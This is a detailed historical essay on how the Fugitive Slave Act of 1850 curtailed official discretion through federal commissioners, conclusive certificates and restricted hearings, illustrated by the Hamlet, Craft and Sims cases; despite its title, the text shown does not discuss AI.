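# How the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 Limited Official Discretion, and What That Implies for AI in Enforcement

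## Why Congress rewrote the fugitive slave law in 1850

The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 was a United States law for returning people who had escaped from slavery into another state. President Millard Fillmore signed it on 18 September 1850 as part of the Compromise of 1850, a set of bills meant to settle disputes between the slave states and the free states, which also admitted California as a free state. The Act amended a 1793 statute, and Congress repealed both in June 1864. Both statutes refer to people who owe "service" or "labor" and don't use the word "slave".

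The process, called rendition, began with a claimant, who was a slaveholder or the slaveholder's agent or attorney. The claimant went to a federal judge or, as Congress expected in most cases, to a commissioner, a part-time officer appointed by a federal circuit court and paid by the claimant for each case. The commissioner issued a warrant, and a federal marshal made the arrest. The commissioner then held a summary hearing, which was short and had no jury, and at which the person claimed as a fugitive could not testify. If the claimant's proof satisfied the commissioner, he signed a certificate of removal, which allowed the claimant to take the person south.

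Congress already had a law that provided for much of this, but it wrote a new one because the officials the old law depended on had largely stopped cooperating.

### A duty that fell on nobody in particular

The trouble began at the Constitutional Convention in the late summer of 1787, when Pierce Butler and Charles Pinckney of South Carolina asked that fugitive slaves and servants be "delivered up like criminals". In *After 1850*, a reassessment of what the law achieved, Pinsker (2018) recounts the northern objections. Delegates said state governors would end up catching slaves at public expense, and Roger Sherman of Connecticut saw no more reason for the public to seize and surrender a slave than a horse. The resulting clause provided that nobody "held to Service or Labour" in one state became free by escaping into another, and that such a person "shall be delivered up on Claim of the Party"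 to whom the labour was due.

That verb is passive and has no agent. Baker points out in *Fugitive Slave Act of 1850* that the clause made the slaveholder's right clear but left open who had to deliver the fugitive. Paul Finkelman adds, in an essay for the House Divided Project, that other parts of the same article of the Constitution gave Congress a role in carrying them out, but this clause did not. So there was a strong argument that Congress could not legislate on the matter at all. Reuben Walworth, the chancellor of New York, took that view in 1835.

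The Fugitive Slave Act of 1793 allowed a slaveholder to seize an alleged fugitive and bring the person before a federal judge or any magistrate of a county, city or town. The claimant received a certificate of removal after proving the claim "to the satisfaction" of that judge or magistrate, by spoken testimony or affidavit (a sworn written statement). The statute set no standard of proof. Baker thinks this procedure was hardly fair to the person claimed, but notes that it left a judge some power to consider whether that person was free.

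Local magistrates mattered so much because the federal government had few officials of its own. According to Finkelman, most states had one federal judge and one federal marshal. A claimant who found someone in a distant county needed the magistrate there, who was a state official.

Northern legislatures made use of this dependence. They passed personal liberty laws, which protected alleged fugitives or denied claimants state help. These laws came in two waves with different aims. The earlier laws mostly addressed kidnapping. A Pennsylvania statute of 1788 set a £100 penalty for taking a free Black resident out of the state by force or trickery to be sold, and by the 1820s several states required a claimant to prove ownership before a state judge, who could refuse removal. The historian Thomas Morris counted seventy relevant statutes in fourteen free states between the 1780s and the 1860s,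 though Pinsker, who cites his catalogue, finds it incomplete.

In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842), the Supreme Court overturned the kidnapping conviction of Edward Prigg, who had taken Margaret Morgan and her children from Pennsylvania to Maryland as slaves after a state judge had released them. Justice Joseph Story's opinion upheld the 1793 Act and forbade states to obstruct the return of fugitives, but it also held that states had no obligation to help.

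That last point led to the second wave of personal liberty laws. Massachusetts passed its "Latimer Law" in 1843, and other states followed with statutes that barred state judges, jailers and other officers from taking any part in renditions. Many judges refused fugitive cases even without such a statute, and some claimed, wrongly in Finkelman's view, that *Prigg* had taken away their jurisdiction.

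*Ten Dollar Judges* (Lee 2023), a history of the commissioners by a retired lawyer of the federal courts' administrative office, concludes that the 1793 Act was by then effectively a dead letter. That is fair as a description of the official process, in which slaveholders had no official who was required to help them. They could still seize a fugitive privately, without a hearing, a right that *Prigg* had confirmed. But private seizure was expensive, and Baker lists two further dangers. Black and white abolitionists often resisted by force, and a claimant who took someone with a good claim to freedom could face legal action.

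### What the drafters wanted to take away

Discretion is an official's freedom to choose among outcomes, or among ways of reaching them, without breaking a rule. An official who receives a claim may have discretion over whether to act, what to decide, and how fast to proceed, and can have one of these without the others. A judge who must hear every case may still be free to rule either way, and a clerk with no say in the result can sometimes prevent it by delaying.

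Under the 1793 Act, a northern magistrate had considerable discretion. He could refuse to hear a claim, since in practice nobody could compel him to. He could find the proof unsatisfactory, because the statute did not define satisfactory proof. He also largely controlled the timing of the hearing, because the Act said little about how to conduct one. After *Prigg*, state legislatures forbade many magistrates to act on these claims at all, which had the same effect on claimants as a magistrate's refusal.

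Senator James Mason of Virginia, the chief drafter of the new law, understood that it would depend on people's willingness to cooperate. In a speech of 28 January 1850, which Baker quotes, he said he feared that northern legislatures and the spirit of their people had damaged the Constitution beyond repair. He granted that a new statute would help, but warned that no law could take effect without "the loyalty of the people to whom it is directed".

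The bill he sponsored relied little on that loyalty. Lee quotes the historian William Freehling, who writes that southern senators thought Northerners "had to be dragooned" because no posse would form if they could refuse to serve, and no slave would go back if their juries could block a claim. Mason told the Senate that without a law to southern specifications, an owner might as well go down into the sea to recover an escaped fish. Southern senators and some northern Democrats voted down every amendment that would have added a jury trial.

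### From Story's letter to the final bill

Story, who wrote the *Prigg* opinion, had proposed using commissioners eight years earlier. On 29 April 1842, about eight weeks after the decision, he wrote to Senator John Berrien of Georgia, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, and enclosed draft legislation. He explained that "State Magistrates now generally refuse to act, & cannot be compelled to act", and proposed letting commissioners of the federal circuit courts exercise whatever powers federal law had given to state magistrates. Several of his fellow justices had agreed with him that this would make it much easier to recapture slaves. The courts, he wrote, would appoint commissioners "in every county". Story's son left this passage out when he published his father's letters in 1851.

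Story's proposal dealt with officials' choice of whether to act. Federal courts appointed the commissioners, so no state legislature could order them to stand aside. The passages that Lee quotes contain no rules on how a commissioner should weigh evidence or how quickly he should rule. Other people added those restrictions later.

How much credit Story deserves is debatable. Lee cites one commentator who counts him among the Act's chief architects, although he died in 1845. The link between Story and the Act is Berrien, who sat on the Senate committee that worked out the Compromise and debated the fugitive bill on the floor in August 1850. Story therefore probably influenced the Act, but Mason is credited with drafting it.

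Southern drafters wrote an early version of the bill that would have let almost any federal officer preside over a fugitive hearing, including postal inspectors and customs collectors. The final Act relied on judges and commissioners instead, so it needed many more commissioners. Some senators expected one in every northern county, as Story had. The Act required the circuit courts to "enlarge the number" from time to time to give claimants "reasonable facilities", but it didn't specify how many commissioners to appoint.

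Lee notes the irony that men who denied the federal government any authority over slavery at home were now building a large federal bureaucracy to protect it elsewhere. One of them, Jefferson Davis of Mississippi, later president of the Confederacy, worried that a federal power to recapture slaves would set a precedent for federal power over slavery itself.

Lee argues that the drafters modeled the commissioner's work on that of an officer they knew from home, the southern justice of the peace. These justices were prominent local men, rarely lawyers, and slave-state law gave them far wider powers over enslaved people than over white citizens. Lee's main example is the runaway statute in Virginia's 1849 code. Whoever caught a suspected runaway took the captive to a justice, who held a summary hearing on whether there was reasonable cause to suspect that the captive had run away. The justice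 then made out a certificate recording the distance from the place of flight and the sum the captor could demand. Other provisions set the fees, required jailers to advertise the captive, and let them sell anyone no owner claimed. The statute treated the whole process as the handling of lost property, and it mentioned no appeal and no rights for the captive.

The 1850 Act is plainly similar, but some of the similarities are stronger evidence of borrowing than others. The Act of 1793 already included a hearing before a magistrate and a certificate of removal. The arrest warrant is better evidence, because Baker lists it among the additions of 1850 and southern justices had long issued warrants of the same kind. On the whole, Lee's argument is persuasive about the type of officer the drafters had in mind, but less persuasive about where each provision came from.

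Moving the procedure north also made it much harsher. A Virginia justice worked in a society that presumed a Black captive was somebody's slave. Free states, as Pinsker stresses, claimed the power to presume that anyone on their soil was free, so in a quick hearing with no defence, a captive there could lose a presumption of freedom that a captive in Virginia did not have.

Mason and Berrien answered that a commissioner would only confirm that the person in front of him was the one the claimant had described, and that anyone with a real claim to freedom could raise it in a southern court after being returned. On that view, the job required almost no judgment, so limiting the commissioner's discretion would do little harm. Lee calls the argument disingenuous, since people sent back into slavery had no realistic access to those courts.

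The House of Representatives gave the bill almost no debate. *The Fugitive Slave Bill* (1850), an antislavery pamphlet that William Harned published in New York that autumn, describes how James Thompson of Pennsylvania spoke for the bill on 12 September and ended by moving the previous question, which cut off discussion. The pamphlet is fiercely partisan, but it prints the roll call: 109 in favour, 75 against and 48 absent or not voting. In the Senate the decisive vote had been 27 to 12, with 21 senators not voting. Free states held 141 seats in the House and slave states held 91, so northern members could have stopped the bill if they had voted together.

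### The first case: James Hamlet

Eight days after Fillmore signed the Act, Thomas J. Clare arrived in New York from Baltimore to claim James Hamlet. Hamlet was about thirty, worked as a porter in a shop at 58 Water Street, and had lived in or near the city for two or three years with his wife and two children. Clare carried a power of attorney from his mother-in-law, Mary Brown, who had signed it with a mark. Section 6 of the Act required agents to have one.

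Clare went to Alexander Gardiner, the clerk of the federal circuit court, who had also been a commissioner since 1845. Section 1 "authorized and required" existing commissioners like him to take on the new work. Clare swore that Hamlet had escaped from Brown in about 1848 and asked for a warrant, as section 6 allowed. Gardiner issued it. Section 5 required marshals and their deputies to execute such warrants, and Benjamin Tallmadge, a deputy and the marshal's son, arrested Hamlet at work.

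The hearing took place in a back room on the second floor of the old City Hall. The two witnesses were Clare himself and Gustavus Brown, the claimant's son. Hamlet insisted that his mother was free and that he was too, but section 6, which governed the hearing, made his testimony inadmissible.

Accounts differ on whether Hamlet had a lawyer. Lee, relying on a recent history of resistance to the Act, says the hearing ended before Hamlet's attorney could arrive. Writers of the time say a lawyer was present. According to *The Fugitive Slave Bill*, Gardiner began without assigning counsel or letting Hamlet send for help, but a sympathiser heard of the case by chance and sent for a member of the New York bar, who arrived in time to cross-examine. Dickinson College's annotated text of the Act, which draws on the *National Anti-Slavery Standard* of 3 October 1850, says Asa Childs, an antislavery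 lawyer, was present after the ruling.

The older accounts deserve more weight. They were written to show how badly the law had treated Hamlet, yet they report that a lawyer arrived late, when no lawyer at all would have made the point more strongly. Counsel most likely missed the start of the hearing but was there by the end, and the unnamed man in the pamphlet may well have been Childs. The date of the hearing is also uncertain, since Lee gives 27 September, the day after the arrest, while Cooper Wingert's essay on Gardiner for Dickinson College gives the 26th.

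Under cross-examination the witnesses admitted that Hamlet had not been working for Brown when he left. She had hired him out to the Baltimore Shot Company, where Clare was a clerk. This did not contradict her claim, since slaveholders commonly hired out the people they held, and Gardiner ruled for her. He issued the certificate of removal under sections 4 and 6. Under section 8 his fee was ten dollars, but it would have been five if he had refused the certificate.

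Clare then said he would demand the marshal's help in getting Hamlet to Baltimore. Childs objected, correctly, that section 9 of the Act first required an affidavit that Clare feared a rescue. Gardiner drew up the papers, Clare swore to his fear, and Hamlet passed from Clare to the marshal. Section 9 now required the arresting officer to take Hamlet to Maryland himself, at the Treasury's expense. Tallmadge took him in handcuffs by carriage to a steamboat and lodged him in a Baltimore slave prison. Hamlet's wife and children did not learn of the ruling until he had gone. The pamphlet puts the public cost at between $70 and $80, but Treasury records, which Lee cites at second hand, show $152.50.

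Clare did not need section 10, which let a claimant bring a court record from home, because he had brought two relatives instead. No account mentions a prosecution under section 7, which punished people for rescuing or hiding fugitives. Black New Yorkers raised $800 to buy Hamlet's freedom, and he was back in the city in October.

Hamlet's case shows how much discretion the Act left to a commissioner willing to use it as the drafters hoped. Gardiner had a statutory duty to take up the claim, but the Act required "satisfactory proof", and he could have found two family witnesses with an interest in the case unsatisfactory. Whether he considered doing so is unknown. He fully complied with the Act's demand for speed, which required claimants to bring the person "forthwith" and commissioners to decide "in a summary manner". *First Arrest under the New Fugitive Slave Bill*, a newspaper report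 reprinted by the House Divided Project, says that the proceedings took "but a very few hours". Former president John Tyler, a Virginia slaveholder and Gardiner's brother-in-law, praised this speed in a letter that Wingert quotes in his Dickinson College essay, writing that Gardiner's "promptitude" had "inspired the whole South with confidence".

### The ten sections

| Section | What it provides | Whom it binds |
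|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existing commissioners must exercise the powers in the Act | Commissioners |
| 2 | Territorial courts may appoint commissioners with the same powers and duties | Commissioners in the territories |
| 3 | Courts must enlarge the number of commissioners | Federal circuit courts |
| 4 | Commissioners share jurisdiction with federal judges and must grant certificates on satisfactory proof | Commissioners |
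| 5 | Marshals must execute warrants, on pain of a $1,000 fine, and are liable for the value of anyone who escapes; officers may summon bystanders | Marshals and deputies; citizens whom an officer summons |
| 6 | Warrant or private seizure, then a summary hearing; no testimony from the alleged fugitive; the certificate is conclusive | The judge or commissioner at the hearing; every other court and magistrate |
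| 7 | Up to $1,000 and six months in prison for obstruction, rescue or concealment, plus $1,000 in damages for each fugitive lost | Everyone, official or private |
| 8 | Fees, including $10 to a commissioner who grants a certificate and $5 to one who refuses | No official; it sets the pay of commissioners, marshals and clerks |
| 9 | If the claimant swears to a fear of rescue, the officer must deliver the person to the home state at Treasury expense | The arresting officer |
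| 10 | A court record from the claimant's state is conclusive proof of escape and of service owed | The judge or commissioner who receives the record |

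## The commissioners and the finality of their certificates

Alexander Gardiner had been a commissioner for five years when Thomas Clare asked him for a warrant against James Hamlet. The Act gave him new powers, but his office dated from 1793, when Congress allowed federal courts to appoint "discreet persons learned in the law" to hold bail hearings in criminal cases. Lee describes how Congress then enlarged the job, with commissioners taking evidence in admiralty cases from 1794 and affidavits in civil cases from 1812. They received an official title only in 1817.

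Two later additions to the commissioners' powers were closer to their work under the 1850 Act. In August 1842, four months after Story's letter to Berrien, Congress gave commissioners the powers of a justice of the peace to arrest, jail or bail people accused of federal crimes. In 1848 it let them hear extradition cases, in which a foreign government demanded the return of an accused person under a treaty. They still could not issue search warrants, try minor offences or give a final judgment in any case.

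The federal circuit courts that appointed commissioners were trial courts on which a Supreme Court justice sat with the local district judge. Commissioners had neither a judge's tenure nor a salary. Before the Act, their fees depended on state law, so commissioners in different states could receive different sums for the same work. Most also had a private law practice. Boston's commissioners in early 1851 included George Ticknor Curtis, a lawyer who wrote treatises on admiralty and copyright; Benjamin Hallett, a lawyer, newspaper editor and Democratic politician; Edward Loring, a state probate judge; and Charles Sumner, an antislavery lawyer whom the Massachusetts legislature elected to the United States Senate that April.

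Nobody kept a national list of commissioners, so it is unclear how many the courts added after 1850, but the number fell far short of one in every county. According to Dickinson College's annotated text of the Act, Justice Robert Grier announced three new commissioners for central and western Pennsylvania in November 1850 and complained that threats had driven others to refuse the work. Lee cites the historian Gautham Rao's finding that only 33 commissioners nationwide asked the Treasury for fees under the Act in 1860. That figure probably understates how many held the office, since section 8 required claimants, not the Treasury, to pay the commissioner.

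### The claimant's choice of official

Section 4 gave commissioners "concurrent jurisdiction" with federal judges, meaning a judge and a commissioner in the same district had equal authority over the same claim. Either could act "in term-time and vacation", so a claimant did not have to wait for a court to sit.

The claimant chose among these officials, and the Act gave the person claimed no right to ask for a different one. An unsympathetic official was therefore much less of an obstacle than under the 1793 Act, when a claimant in a remote county might have only one magistrate to turn to. In April 1851, Curtis heard the case of Thomas Sims. Sumner held the same powers as Curtis and was one of the lawyers trying to free Sims, but the claimant never had to go before him.

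The drawback for claimants was that each official could send them to somebody else. This happened in October 1850, when two agents came to Boston to capture William and Ellen Craft. The Crafts had escaped from Georgia in 1848, with the light-skinned Ellen dressed as an elderly white slaveholder and William posing as her servant. The antislavery press had made them famous.

On 21 October the agents, Willis Hughes and John Knight, asked for a warrant from Levi Woodbury, the Supreme Court justice who sat on the Boston circuit. Woodbury told them he was "not the proper person" and sent them to George Lunt, the federal district attorney, who also turned them away. That evening they went to Hallett's house. Hallett said they needed no warrant and could seize the Crafts themselves, which section 6 allowed. Hughes gave him a copy of the Act, and Hallett agreed to read it overnight.

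The next morning Hallett told the agents to hire a lawyer and change the wording of the warrant. They hired Seth Thomas. On the 23rd Thomas applied to the district judge, Peleg Sprague, who refused and told him to find another commissioner. On the 24th he went to Curtis, who asked him to come back after all six Boston commissioners had met with Woodbury and Sprague. On the 25th Woodbury, the first man the agents had asked, issued the warrant in open court. By then friends had hidden the Crafts, who later sailed for England.

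Lee thinks the officials were confused about a new law, which fits Hallett's behaviour. It fits the two judges less well, because sections 4 and 6 plainly gave them the power to issue the warrant. (Lee attributes this power to section 1, which deals only with commissioners.) Nearly all the details come from letters that Hughes and Knight wrote to Georgia newspapers after they had failed, so they had a motive to blame Boston's officials. Still, outright sabotage is unlikely, at least by the commissioners, because Curtis helped organize a public meeting in support of the Act a month later, and Hallett spoke at it.

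The most likely explanation is that nobody wanted to be the first to act. The Act required commissioners as a group to hear claims, but it set no penalty for a commissioner who sent a claimant to one of his several colleagues. Southern newspapers publicised the delay, and the Boston court did not repeat it. Curtis quickly issued the warrants in the next two cases, Shadrach Minkins's and Thomas Sims's.

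### What a certificate settled

Under Section 6, the certificate of removal stated that the person owed service to the claimant and had escaped. It was "conclusive" of the claimant's right to take the person back to the state named in the claim. It also protected the claimant from "all molestation" by "any process issued by any court, judge, magistrate, or other person whomsoever". "Process" covers any order that brings a person under a court's control, such as an arrest warrant, a summons or a writ.

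The Act also provided no appeal, so a higher court could not correct a commissioner who had misread the evidence or the law. Before 1850 commissioners had made no final decisions in any kind of case. Congress now let them make final decisions in fugitive slave cases, which nobody could review.

The rule had some precedent. In *Sims's Case* (1851), a Massachusetts decision on the Act, Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw cited an older Pennsylvania ruling, *Wright v. Deacon*. In *Wright*, a person held under a certificate from the 1793 Act had sued the jailer in state court, and the judges threw out the suit because it would have defeated the certificate. The 1850 Act made this protection explicit and extended it to every court in the country.

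The remaining recourse was habeas corpus, a court order that requires a custodian to justify holding someone. The judge asks only whether the custody is lawful, so it isn't an appeal. The Constitution forbids Congress to suspend habeas corpus except during rebellion or invasion. Fillmore asked his attorney general, John Crittenden, whether the bill suspended it, and Crittenden advised in September 1850 that it did not. In his view, a court could still ask why someone was in custody, and the certificate was a sufficient answer.

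On this reading, the writ survived but had little use. A judge could still free a person held without a certificate or under a forged one. He could not ask whether the commissioner had believed a lying witness, or whether the captive was in fact free, because the certificate had settled the right of removal. He might not even order the custodian to appear. Shaw explained that a court should refuse the writ if the petition itself showed that the prisoner would have to be returned to custody.

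Sims's lawyers tested all this in April 1851. Sims had escaped from Savannah in February by hiding on a ship. Officers arrested him in Boston on 3 April on a warrant from Curtis, who also conducted the hearing. During it, Sumner and two other lawyers sought habeas corpus first from Shaw, then from the full Massachusetts court, Sprague and finally Woodbury.

The Massachusetts judges unanimously refused to issue the writ. Curtis had not yet signed a certificate, so Shaw could not rely on its finality. He held instead that the arrest was made under a valid law. He added that state judges had less reason to step in because federal judges could also issue the writ.

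Justice Woodbury of the Supreme Court still had Sims's petition before him on Friday 11 April, when Curtis ruled for the claimant. That afternoon Woodbury returned Sims to the marshal, Thomas read the certificate into the record, and Woodbury closed the case. The petition gained Sims nothing once the certificate existed.

Abolitionists also tried to move Sims into state custody before Curtis could rule. Sims had stabbed an officer during his arrest, so they got a Massachusetts justice of the peace to issue a warrant for assault. Hallett issued a federal warrant for the same stabbing. The marshal, Charles Devens, then refused to give Sims up, arguing that the federal warrant took precedence. The certificate's protection had not yet begun, but a commissioner's ordinary power to order arrests kept Sims out of state custody.

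### When a commissioner refused

The Act did not make refusals final. Section 6 made certificates conclusive only for the person "in whose favor granted", and a commissioner who refused a claim issued no certificate. Section 8 set his fee for a refusal but gave the refusal no legal effect. As the text stands, a claimant who lost could go to another commissioner or a judge, or return to the same commissioner with better papers. In 1851, Commissioner George Meeker of Chicago released Moses Johnson because Johnson did not match the claimant's written description. The claimant could have tried again under the Act with a corrected description.

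Mason and Berrien's claim that a commissioner only confirmed identity supports this reading. If they were right, a commissioner's refusal would not decide who owned the person's labour, and a new claim would not contradict it. In the Craft case, no one treated a refusal at the warrant stage as final. Woodbury and Sprague had both turned the agents away, but Woodbury issued the warrant two days after Sprague's refusal.

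A claimant needed only one certificate, so the person claimed had to win every hearing. If a claimant had an even chance before each of three commissioners, and each decided independently, the chance of obtaining at least one certificate would be seven in eight, rather than one in two before a single commissioner.

In practice a second attempt was harder than this suggests, because the claimant had to find and seize the person again and pay another fee, and someone who had just won release had good reason to leave. How often claimants tried is uncertain, but the Act clearly left them the option, while a person who lost had no second hearing available.

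### The judicial-power objection

Opponents of the Act argued that Congress could not give this decision to commissioners at all. The argument has three premises:

1. Deciding whether a person must go into the custody of someone who claims his labour is an exercise of the judicial power of the United States.
2. Article III of the Constitution gives that power to courts whose judges serve "during good Behaviour", which in effect means for life, and whose pay Congress cannot reduce.
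3. Commissioners did not have such tenure or such pay.

If all three are true, every certificate that a commissioner signed was void.

The argument was about what counted as judicial power, since nobody disputed that commissioners lacked tenure and a salary. Sims's lawyers, Robert Rantoul and Charles Loring (not Commissioner Loring), put the objection to Curtis in person. *Trial of Thomas Sims* (1851) prints their arguments and Curtis's decision. Rantoul relied on Story's opinion in *Prigg*, which had described a slaveholder's claim as a case within the judicial power. He also pointed out that a commissioner had to weigh facts, as judges do.

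The lack of an appeal made the objection stronger. *The Antislavery Judge Reconsidered* (2011), an article on how judges treated the Act, explains why. In *Martin v. Hunter's Lessee* (1816), the Supreme Court had said that the whole judicial power must rest in federal courts "either in an original or appellate form". An officer who was not a judge could therefore make a first decision, as marshals and other officials sometimes did, provided that a court could review it. But no court could review a commissioner's certificate.

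Rantoul told Curtis that the Act authorized him to decide "ultimately and without appeal" who was a fugitive. When Loring made the same point, Curtis interrupted with "Unassailable!" Loring thanked him and called the decision "wholly unassailable by all the courts of the United States".

Shaw had already used history to answer the objection. He argued that the 1793 Act had given the same decision to county and town magistrates, who had no life tenure and no federal salary. Many members of the Congress that passed it had probably helped write the Constitution, and they evidently saw no problem. State and federal courts had upheld that law, and the country had accepted it for nearly sixty years. Shaw added that every government has officials whose work is partly judicial and partly administrative. His Massachusetts examples included bank commissioners and the sheriffs who presided over juries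 assessing damage from new roads.

He then conceded that the argument from judicial power "would be entitled to very grave consideration" if nobody had ever applied the 1793 law or ruled on it. So he upheld the Act mainly because he thought earlier decisions bound him.

Those decisions fit the new law less closely than Shaw claimed. The 1793 Act let a claimant use state magistrates, who got their authority from their states, whereas the 1850 Act relied on officers appointed by federal courts. The 1793 Act also made the certificate only a "sufficient warrant" for removal and had no clause excluding other courts, though Pennsylvania's judges had read something like one into it. Shaw was right that both laws gave the decision to people without tenure, but he did not discuss whether it mattered that the 1850 Act made that decision more final.

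### Curtis's answer in the Sims case

Curtis gave his own answer on 11 April, in a long opinion that Lee believes was the first by a federal judicial officer on whether the Act was constitutional. He accepted from *Prigg* that a fugitive claim was a case under the Constitution, but he said Congress could decide how far to involve the courts and what form the proceeding should take. He gave examples from Roman, English, Massachusetts and federal law of officials who were not judges but made decisions of a judicial kind.

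Curtis concluded from these that some inquiries have a "special, limited and ministerial nature" and that Congress may give them to other officers. A ministerial act applies a fixed rule and calls for no judgment. Curtis admitted that the line between ministerial and judicial work was hard to define. He placed fugitive hearings on the ministerial side by comparing them with extradition between states, in which one state returns an accused person who has fled from another. The official who orders the return does not decide whether the person is guilty, and Curtis said that a commissioner likewise decided only whether to send someone back. Curtis called his own decision final, but only on whether Sims should go back to Georgia.

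This was a reasonable description of the words on the certificate, and it avoided a conflict with Crittenden's opinion. Crittenden needed the commissioner's decision to be conclusive so that a court could not reopen it on habeas corpus, while Curtis needed it to settle so little that it did not require a judge. Both could be right if the decision was final about removal but left the person's status open for a later court.

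But no later court had to hear the case. When a state sends back an accused criminal, it hands him to public officers, and a court must try him on a charge before anyone can punish him. The Act sent an alleged fugitive to the claimant without naming a southern court, requiring a hearing there, or making the claimant promise to produce the person. Rantoul complained that it sent people back "not to any trial that Congress has provided for". The antislavery lawyer Thomas Talbot, whom *The Antislavery Judge Reconsidered* quotes, argued that an officer who conducts a preliminary proceeding must know which tribunal will conduct the final one, but a commissioner could not have named that tribunal.

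Loring pressed Curtis on the same point, saying that the ruling would order Sims "delivered up directly to the claimant's hands, as a slave". Curtis replied that he would certify only that somebody who owed service had escaped and that Sims was that person. He said this was different from certifying that a man was a slave. But if a certain man owes service to James Potter, and Sims is that man, then Sims owes service to Potter. The claimant could act on that conclusion even though Curtis had left it out.

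At least one senator from a slave state evidently knew that the promised southern trial might never happen. During the 1850 debates, Joseph Underwood of Kentucky asked whether, if the South had no obligation to hold a jury trial, Northerners might insist on a full examination where the arrest took place. *The Antislavery Judge Reconsidered* takes this to mean that Underwood thought the commissioner's hearing was the final one, which is a lot to infer from a question.

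What happened to Sims supports the critics. Officers put him on a ship before dawn on 12 April, the day after the ruling. In Savannah he received thirty-nine lashes. He then passed through the slave markets of Charleston and New Orleans, and a bricklayer in Vicksburg, Mississippi, bought him. His lawyers had tried to show that he was born free in Florida, but Curtis had rejected their evidence and refused them time to find more. No later official considered the question before Potter got Sims back. A southern court could in principle have considered it afterwards, but Lee's account of the months after the ruling mentions no court hearing.

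Curtis's own work also doesn't fit the word "ministerial" well. He heard several days of argument, decided whether an Act of Congress was constitutional, and judged whether the witnesses had identified the right man. He explained himself at length, though someone applying a fixed rule would have had little to explain. He wrote that he would "have been glad to have been relieved of this labor and responsibility" by any competent court, but none had stepped in.

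The courts had relied on one another. Shaw relied on older decisions and observed that federal judges could issue writs of habeas corpus. Woodbury closed the case once Curtis had ruled, and Curtis cited Shaw's opinion from earlier that week. Each man had a respectable legal reason. As a result, none of them treated the judicial-power objection as a new question, although Shaw had said it would deserve serious thought if it were one.

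*The Antislavery Judge Reconsidered* argues that the law in the early 1850s was open enough for a judge to rule either way, and that leading antislavery judges upheld the Act partly because they believed the Union depended on it. Shaw's concession is good evidence for the first claim. A note he added to his opinion gives some support to the second, since it describes the return of fugitives as essential to the peace and formation of the Union. The article also suggests that the modern Supreme Court would almost certainly accept the objection, citing *Northern Pipeline* (1982), which limited what Congress can assign to judges without life tenure. The Supreme Court of the time upheld the Act in *Ableman v. Booth* (1859).

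## What a commissioner was allowed to hear

No court could correct a certificate of removal, so the hearing was usually the last chance to find out whether the claimant had the right person. The Act limited that hearing to a few questions. Under section 6, a commissioner had to grant the certificate if he received "satisfactory proof" that the person claimed owed service to the claimant in the claimant's home state, that this person had escaped from there, and that the prisoner was the same person.

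Nothing else about the prisoner's life counted. The Act covered past escapes and set no time limit, so a claimant could pursue someone who had lived in the North for decades. *Fugitive Slave Renditions and the Proslavery Crisis of Confidence in Federalism, 1850–1860* (Wingert, 2023) describes how the Missouri slaveholder Pleasant Ellington went to Indianapolis in June 1853 to claim John Freeman, alleging that Freeman had escaped in 1836. A job and a family in a free state, such as James Hamlet had, did not help either.

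### Two ways to prove a claim

Section 6 let a claimant bring witnesses to the commissioner, who took down their sworn statements. A magistrate or other officer in the home state could instead take the statements and certify them under an official seal for the claimant to carry north. The claimant also had to prove the prisoner's identity by affidavit.

Under the Act, the seal established only the "competency of the proof", which meant that the commissioner could admit the paper as evidence but still find it unconvincing. Lee reads the seal as enough to establish identity too, which goes beyond the Act's text.

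Section 10 gave claimants a second option. Before travelling, a claimant could go to a court in the home state and prove the escape and the service owed. The court then recorded what the claimant had proved, with a "general description" of the missing person. A northern commissioner who received a certified transcript of that record had to treat it as "full and conclusive evidence" of the escape and the service owed. He could decide only whether the prisoner was the person in the record.

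| | Section 6 | Section 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Who weighs the proof of service and escape | The commissioner | A court in the claimant's home state |
| What the claimant brings | Witnesses, or sealed statements from the home state | A certified transcript of the court's record, plus proof of identity if necessary |
| What the commissioner may doubt | Service owed, escape and identity | Identity |

Historians disagree about whether section 10 was a separate procedure, and Lee sets out both positions. Stanley Campbell, whose book *The Slave Catchers* (1968) was for decades the standard study of enforcement, treated section 10 as a catch-all that restated the rules of section 6. Robert Churchill, in a 2020 history of the Underground Railroad, argues that section 10 gave claimants another way to prove a claim.

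The text favours Churchill. A commissioner could reject a section 6 affidavit as unsatisfactory, but he could not reject a section 10 record on the two facts it covered. The end of section 10 also lets claimants rely on "other satisfactory proofs" instead of a record, which would be a strange addition if the two sections described the same procedure.

Lawyers of the time also treated section 10 as distinct. At Shadrach Minkins's hearing in Boston in February 1851, the claimant's lawyer offered affidavits and a certified Virginia record expressly as evidence under section 10, according to *Report of the Proceedings*, which covers the prosecution that followed Minkins's rescue. Three years later, Richard Henry Dana Jr., representing another alleged fugitive in Boston, Anthony Burns, argued that a claimant could not combine the two procedures. This mattered because a live witness to an escape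 might contradict the record, and a claimant who could use both would benefit from the witness while the record protected him from the contradiction.

Mason and Berrien's assurance that a commissioner would only confirm identity fairly described section 10. It was wrong about section 6, under which a commissioner also had to decide whether the person owed service and had escaped.

### What an affidavit could not show

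On either route, the evidence could be entirely *ex parte*, meaning that one side gave it without the other present. This was almost inevitable with papers from the home state, because the person they concerned was far away and had no notice of the proceeding. A court's finding ordinarily binds only people who had a chance to contest it. Under section 10, a man in Boston could first learn of a Virginia court's finding after his arrest, when it was already conclusive.

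Even a sincere affidavit had a further weakness. Evidence helps to choose between two possibilities only if it is likelier under one of them than under the other. In terms of odds:

*odds that a claim is true, given the affidavit = odds beforehand × (chance that a true claimant has such an affidavit ÷ chance that a false claimant has one)*

If true and false claimants can both always produce the affidavit, the fraction equals one and the odds do not change.

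Suppose 90 of 100 claims are true, 10 are mistaken or fraudulent, and every claimant has a witness who swears to the prisoner's identity. A commissioner who relies on the affidavits will grant all 100 certificates and send 10 free people into slavery. He cannot do better by reading the affidavits more carefully, because the false ones contain the same sworn identification as the true ones.

Now suppose that the commissioner can hear from the prisoners. All 100 may deny the claim, so a denial alone is as uninformative as the affidavit. But six of the ten free people can name an employer or neighbour who knew them before the supposed escape, and the commissioner can send for that person. Two of the other ninety find a friend who will lie for them. The commissioner releases all eight, so four free people are sent south instead of ten, and two valid claims fail. These figures are invented, but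 they show that the prisoner's account mattered because it could include details that somebody could check.

Affidavits had some value as evidence, because the risk of a perjury charge would have deterred some false claimants. But it would not have stopped a witness who honestly mistook one man for another, or a slave catcher who expected nobody to investigate.

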